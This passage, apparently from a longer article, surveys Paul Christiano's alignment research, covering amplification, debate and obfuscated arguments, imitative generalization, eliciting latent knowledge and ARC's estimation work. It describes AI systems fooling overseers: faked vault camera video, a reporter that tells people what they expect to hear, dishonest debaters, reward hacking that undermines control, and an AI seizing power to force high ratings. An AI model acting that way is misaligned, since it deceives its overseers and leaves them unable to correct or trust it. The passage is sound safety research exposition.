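If developers use the network, it could mislead people whenever it works in that language, because it has learned things about the language that its overseer does not know. If they instead rely only on what the tree can work out, their translator will be worse than that of a competitor who ignores the problem. A commenter on an earlier post had noted that machine learning can learn to translate before it can learn enough linguistics to recreate that ability. Amplification may therefore require learning a harder skill to reach an easier one. Christiano agreed that this limits iterated amplification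 in general.

In 2016 Christiano hoped that the learning could take place inside the tree. Around then he also began to think of amplification as supplying, at best, an "enlightened prior", a careful person's starting beliefs, which some other process would update on the data. In 2021 he still thought learning inside the tree was not obviously impossible, and he said nobody had yet written up a clean argument against it.

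### What the overseer does not know

In the translation example, the overseer lacks the model's relevant knowledge, which informed oversight requires. Christiano had named that problem in 2016. Greater intelligence alone does not give an overseer this knowledge. For example, a model asked for an original story could lightly rewrite an obscure one, and a far cleverer judge who had never seen the source would not notice. Christiano later called his early idea of informed oversight vague and said he had not worked out which parts of it were hard, or even necessary, until he had gone through many examples.

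In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Christiano tried to define what the overseer needs. One can ask an overseer what it believes, but a program's beliefs are harder to find out. If a chess program chooses a move, one can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position, but assuming that it is imitating a human player leads to a different inference. Christiano required the overseer to be better informed than the program under every reasonable interpretation, instead of choosing one.

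To say what "better informed" means, he introduced an observer with expectations E. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations and E₂ those ascribed to the program. The overseer *dominates* the program, from the observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, the observer keeps trusting the overseer even after learning what the program believes. If the overseer expects a bridge to last 40 years and the program's behaviour implies 80, the observer should expect about 40. A method of oversight is *ascription universal* if it yields an overseer that dominates any given program, ideally while using only slightly more resources than the program does.

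For instance, if the program proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor, a universal overseer will know about any backdoor the observer would expect to work. The guarantee depends on the observer, so an observer ignorant of chemistry might trust an overseer that is about to cause a chemical disaster. Christiano considered this a defect of the definition and hoped someone would find a better one.

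Christiano believed that whether iterated amplification was aligned depended largely on whether HCH, the ideal tree, was ascription universal. He worried most about programs that a search had selected only because they fit the data. If such a program reasons in familiar steps, the people in the tree can follow the steps, see that they explain the data and learn to trust them. But a program might predict what happens in a room with Alice and Bob by simulating the room's atoms. The people in the tree would then have to discover which patterns of atoms are Alice and Bob before they could learn what the program implies about them. Christiano hoped that finding these patterns would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He also wrote that none of the practical versions of amplification or debate he had listed was plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms". He wrote this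 seven months before AI Impacts interviewed him, and it supports his later account.

In his June 2020 post, "Inaccessible information", Christiano turned from the overseer to the facts it cannot reach. Information is *accessible* if people can check it, or if a model trained on facts they can check also reports it correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible, but what she is thinking is not, even if a model predicts her words by keeping track of her thoughts. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get excellent forecasts. They could check each forecast against the sky, but they would still have no way to get an explanation of gravity out of the network.

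Training the model to explain itself does not obviously help, because people can reward only explanations that look right to them. A model that gives whatever explanation it predicts its trainers want to hear would score at least as well as one that accurately reports the information it has.

People could decline to use what they cannot check, but Christiano thought they would lose to those who did use it. He compared people who declined to a company that makes every decision by running controlled tests on easily measured quantities. The company would neglect everything it couldn't measure, and in time its code would become unmaintainable and its customers would lose patience. An AI with a simple, checkable goal could use everything it knows to pursue it, but an AI meant to help people flourish could not, because it is hard to check whether people are flourishing. Amplification narrows the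 gaps in speed, size and experience between people and the systems they train, but Christiano expected that there would eventually be knowledge it could not produce, however far questions were divided.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Christiano came to doubt that a very large tree's conclusions would be reliable, even if a model could memorise the tree. His evidence came from *debate*, a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. They repaired several faults in the rules but could not repair one. In *Debate update* (2020), they reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

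For example, take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Suppose the judge does not understand the test. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no divisor between 2 and its square root. She splits that range into ten equal parts and claims that each contains no divisor. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but cannot say which, because finding out would mean factoring the number. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the dishonest debater then splits the part he chose into ten again. After three rounds, the chance that he has picked the part containing the divisor every time is one in a thousand, and the full argument has about 300 rounds.

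The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because if the number really were prime, an honest debater could make the same argument and every step would be true. In amplification no one is trying to mislead, but the tree could still produce such an argument from steps that each look sound to the person checking them. Christiano said in 2021 that this should have been obvious in advance, but that there had been too many parts that might be broken to give each the attention it deserved.

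Debate needs to break arguments up in this way because people may need far more steps than an AI to follow the same reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when the AI's own version is short, the version a person could judge can be too long for the AI to write out. Debaters therefore explore only one path through the longer version, and can miss the error in an obfuscated argument because it lies on another path.

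In 2025 researchers proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability without having to find the false one. The prover then says which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the disputed subclaims. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 90 percent chance of being free of divisors. If the parts were independent, the whole claim would be only about 35 percent likely. To show that an estimate is wrong, the prover would need to know where the divisor is, and she can't find it either. Under the researchers' assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

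The proof's main assumption is *stability*, meaning that a true claim must have at least one supporting argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Many long arguments lack this property. If 10,000 steps must all hold, a doubt of 0.01 percent about each cuts the chance that they all do to about 37 percent. An honest prover who has only such an argument may fail to establish a true claim. One commenter admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that break problems into parts. The proof shows that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. It is a real advance against false claims, but it helps less when an overseer needs to confirm true ones, and it makes no progress on the translation problem.

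### Letting people judge what the data teach

Christiano's answer to the translation problem was *imitative generalization*, which he first described in mid-2020 as "learning the prior". A program no longer searches for whatever network best fits the data. It searches for a body of knowledge, *z*, that people can understand, such as a dictionary and grammar of the unknown language. It chooses the *z* that maximises

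log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*)

The first term measures how plausible people find *z* before seeing the data. In the second, *xᵢ* is a question from the data, *yᵢ* is its known answer, and P is the probability that a person who takes *z* as true would give that answer. People then use the highest-scoring *z* to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate them. Each person considers one sentence at a time with the dictionary to hand, so nobody has to read a billion sentences. In practice, models trained on a sample of people's judgments would supply most of the numbers.

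Barnes gave a simpler example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the photographs that people want to label stand on grass. A network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People find it far more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. If they give that description a probability of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million, and both fit the data equally well, the description scores higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

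That margin is modest. If the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 95 percent and the description gave only 90 percent, the snow rule would overtake the description after 128 photographs. The prior decides between explanations that fit about equally well, so the method works only if the search can find an explanation that people understand and that fits nearly as well as anything a network would learn.

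Barnes thought this was the central difficulty. A program cannot easily search through long texts, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. She considered letting *z* be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then reject a network in which a part labelled "snow" was enough to trigger the part labelled "husky". But nobody knew whether such notes could convey everything a large network has learned.

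The method also does not prevent rare disasters. A commenter imagined a model that rarely gives a catastrophic answer. If it gives one in every 100,000 answers on average, there is a 90 percent chance that 10,000 training answers will include none, and a 63 percent chance that the next 100,000 will include at least one. Christiano agreed. He was trying to give people enough knowledge to tell good behaviour from bad, and he left rare failures to other techniques.

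Amplification still has a large part in this scheme. A *z* that held everything a powerful model knows might be trillions of words long, too long for anyone to read, so Christiano proposed that a second model store it and produce any piece on request. A person working with copies of an AI model would look up the relevant pieces, judge how plausible they are and work out what they imply for each question. Amplification would supply the judgment to go with the knowledge from the data, much like the "enlightened prior" he remembered from 2016. This is a more demanding role than before, because the assisted person now needs sound starting beliefs as well as sound answers.

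When he proposed the scheme, Christiano said he had expected amplification to need a larger reworking but no longer knew of a clear obstruction to it. By March 2021 he had thought of one: a model could represent the world in such an alien way that the best *z* predicts the data without mentioning anything people care about.

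## Eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments and his view since 2021

Christiano next took up that obstacle. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. They assumed for the sake of argument that amplification would work as its supporters hoped, and concluded that the problem would remain.

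### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery, and the owner sees inside only through a camera. As in Christiano's earlier story about faked video, the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video people rate most highly. A network called the *predictor* takes the start of a video and a planned series of actions and predicts the rest of the video.

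Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or block the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond, and the video would look perfect. But the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations to predict what the camera will show.

Developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope its answers stayed honest in harder ones.

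At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude from them.

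In the training cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. Human mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches every label and a perfect translator is marked wrong on those 100. Later, when the AI finds a plan that would fool people, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that training would produce the simulator. They did not predict that it would, but the possibility was enough to reject the method by Christiano's worst-case standard.

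### Better-informed people

An obvious improvement is to collect labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gets the label wrong.

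But a reporter could pass this test by checking all hundred weaknesses using only ideas that people already have. It would then miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next strategy uses amplification, debate or a similar method to give people AI assistants that help them learn new science and so understand more of what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the assistants would be honest and as helpful as their abilities allowed, which set aside the errors, manipulation and obfuscated arguments that had worried earlier critics. Christiano had spent years on those problems, and by 2021 he thought the most severe obstacles were those that arise even with honest, helpful assistants.

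The remaining problem is the amount of computation required. The predictor acquires its knowledge by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's weights. The assistants have to acquire the same knowledge in a form that people can follow, which may take more computation. Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, and training assistants who could explain everything it knows takes 1,000. A developer with only 110 units will get assistants who can explain only part of it. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within that part will pass every test the assisted people can set, but will still miss tampering that depends on the rest.

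As an example, Christiano and colleagues suggested that a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They granted that someone might yet answer the counterexample by showing that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can, at a similar cost, but they did not see how to show this.

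Imitative generalization was meant to close this gap by using gradient descent to search for knowledge that people would then use. It can fail when that knowledge is in an alien representation, a counterexample Christiano had thought of by March 2021. People might receive an excellent model of the vault in terms of atoms, with no entry for "diamond" or "robber". They could use it to predict the video, but not to tell whether the diamond was there.

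Christiano and colleagues did not think this was hopeless. They imagined aliens handing humanity the code of a simulation in which we live. Discovering its rules through science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might recognise themselves in it within a few years. They wanted a procedure that an amplification tree could carry out, given enough time, to recognise the right match between a model and human concepts, but they did not have one. The assisted people therefore still had a model that predicts well and no reliable way to question it.

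The remaining strategies changed how training chooses between reporters that answer equally well. Developers could penalise heavy computation, since a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator must reason through a person's whole view of the scene. But if the predictor is large enough, looking things up could take more computation than simulating a person. Developers could also penalise contradictions between answers about many similar scenes, but a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent. These penalties make dishonesty harder in some cases, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes several of them as worth pursuing.

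Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that the worst-case problem had a solution, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

### What was left for amplification

Amplification kept a place in the larger plan. If the best way to train a very capable AI were to reward it for baking delicious cakes, the AI might end up seizing power and forcing people to give every cake full marks. Christiano and his colleagues hoped to use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that would let an assisted person bake equally good cakes. A solution to ELK would translate any part of those instructions that people couldn't understand. The assisted person would then score predicted futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and a new model would be trained on the scores. Christiano and his colleagues thought much of the difficulty lay in the translation.

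Christiano also thought the method had some practical value even without that plan. In 2021 he judged that work on amplification would help moderately with evaluation, and in 2023 he commented that some oversight schemes do not depend on HCH being good. For example, a company can give its reviewers AI assistants without assuming that an endless tree of reviewers would reach wise conclusions.

The ELK report describes similar hopes among people who expected alignment to go well in practice. Some thought models would simply turn out to be honest. Others thought methods that break tasks into parts people understand would be good enough for weaker AIs, which could then help solve the rest. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that did not rely on either hope.

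### Reasoning without proof

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* left open the lead that a translator and a simulator might give consistent answers for different reasons. To use this difference, a developer would need a way to state why a network behaves as it does. A proof would be enough, but proofs about large networks are usually too hard to find. Running the network many times shows how it behaved in those runs, but not why.

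Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, studied a kind of argument between the two. It begins with a default. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, treat them as independent and estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Then revise the estimate whenever someone points out a connection.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number near one million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If *x* and *x* + 2 are independent, the chance that both are prime is 1/13.8², so there should be about 5.2 pairs per 1,000 integers.

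The chance that *x* + 2 is prime depends on whether *x* is prime. If *x* is a large prime, it is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A large prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, *x* + 2 is a multiple of 3. So *x* + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds for an ordinary number. That multiplies the estimate by ¾, and every larger prime makes a smaller correction of the same kind.

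| Connection taken into account | Correction | Pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.2 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 10.5 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 7.9 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 7.4 |
| Divisibility by 7 | × 35/36 | 7.2 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.97 | 6.9 |

The final figure appears to agree with actual counts, though nobody has proved that it needs no further correction. Noticing a new connection can overturn an estimate completely. For primes near a million that differ by one, the same default gives 5.2 pairs per 1,000, but the true number is zero because one number in each pair is even.

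Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and the table also shows an example of this. The point about odd numbers is correct, but on its own it moves the estimate from 1.7 below the final figure to 3.6 above it. Someone could therefore mislead the person weighing the arguments by choosing which true ones to present.

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Christiano and his co-authors sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three-quarters of them. They warned against taking that figure too seriously. They wanted a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess.

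It is easy to write a bad estimator. Suppose an estimator always guesses the midpoint of whatever range people can prove, and A and B are two quantities that each equal 0 or 1. If nobody can prove anything about the four possible combinations, the estimator gives each a probability of one half. Those probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. The paper lists six conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet, including that its guesses add up properly and that it respects proofs. According to the paper, no known estimator met all six.

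### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale, and each indicates a diamond on 90 percent of days. If they were independent, both would do so on 81 percent of days, but both do so on 90 percent. The explanation is that they respond to the same diamond. If someone hacks both one day so that they indicate a diamond, the readings look normal, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for their agreement.

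*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a *mechanistic anomaly* as an input on which a model does well for a "different reason" than the one behind its good performance in general. To detect one, researchers would first find an argument that explains why the model usually does well, then check whether the same argument predicts that it will do well on the new input. If the argument does not predict this and the model does well anyway, they would flag the input.

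This would get around the human simulator, because nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts or trust its answers. People need to know only that the diamond was there in the ordinary cases. The method would also flag harmless changes, such as a new and effective way to guard the diamond. It needs an explanation detailed enough to separate the two causes, because one based only on the sensors usually agreeing would fit the hacked day as well as any other.

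The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, reports that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher could not "even begin to articulate" how the detection would work, and ARC has mostly set detection aside while it studies why models do well.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple safety scheme in which developers build a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that set it off, and train the model to stop producing such outputs. But tests usually miss very rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. ARC wants to estimate the failure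 rate from the network's weights instead.

Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a "mechanistic" estimate can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

In the personal account's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 of them score +1, the scores add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by 1,000 to get 0.04. Mechanistic estimation starts from the presumption that the unchecked numbers average zero, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets an estimate very close to zero. That estimate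 could be terrible if the presumption were wrong, but ARC is betting that someone could then find an argument explaining why it was wrong, and that the estimator could use that argument.

The method has worked on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) described a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights, without running it. The procedure tracks statistical summaries of the signals, such as their averages and spreads, from one layer to the next. For wide networks, it beats sampling in theory and in practice. Hilton compared this to the base case of a proof by induction and expected the next step, following a network as it trains, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several other problems, again without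 learned parameters.

ARC also tried to prove a stronger claim. The squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/*n* after *n* samples, so the sum of these errors over all *n* is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, and so does slightly better than sampling. This would have given researchers a purely formal target for AI systems to search for, without having to define "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) presents estimators that achieve this on several problems, along with a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample just as ARC was about to publish.

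Hilton and colleagues, who include Christiano, called this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. The work had taken about a person-year, and they judged it a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted at the start that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

The larger gap concerns trained networks. Under its plan, ARC must notice structure as training adds it to a network and turn that structure into advice for the estimator. According to the personal account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The account also describes the question of what to align a model *to* as the most neglected part of the agenda.

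### His position in 2026

Christiano, who had earlier headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) described its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gave this less than even odds. He put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent, and thought that if it failed, there was a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

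He presented this as a backup plan. He guessed that existing methods had a 20 to 30 percent chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they did, developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. Those methods include changes to training, monitoring, and AI advice to human overseers. Oversight that relies on AI advice fails, he wrote, once people "cannot recognize malicious behavior even if pointed out to them". He did not discuss amplification by name, so the remaining 70 to 80 percent is not his estimate that amplification would work. He also thought developers might well lose control by carelessly using methods that could have succeeded.

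In the comments, a reader asked how ARC would make sure that an explanation preserves the meaning people intended. A respondent for ARC answered that its current problems are precisely defined, but that it will still eventually have to identify things like the presence of a diamond, perhaps as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. The respondent called ARC's ideas about this "far from a complete story". According to another reply, ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

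Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" and put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. He wrote that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggested this could lead agents to undermine human control. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He had already warned that his figures were not stable estimates.

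According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Patel does not single out amplification in the summary, and describes the remaining hope as AI systems working out a solution themselves while their abilities are rapidly increasing.
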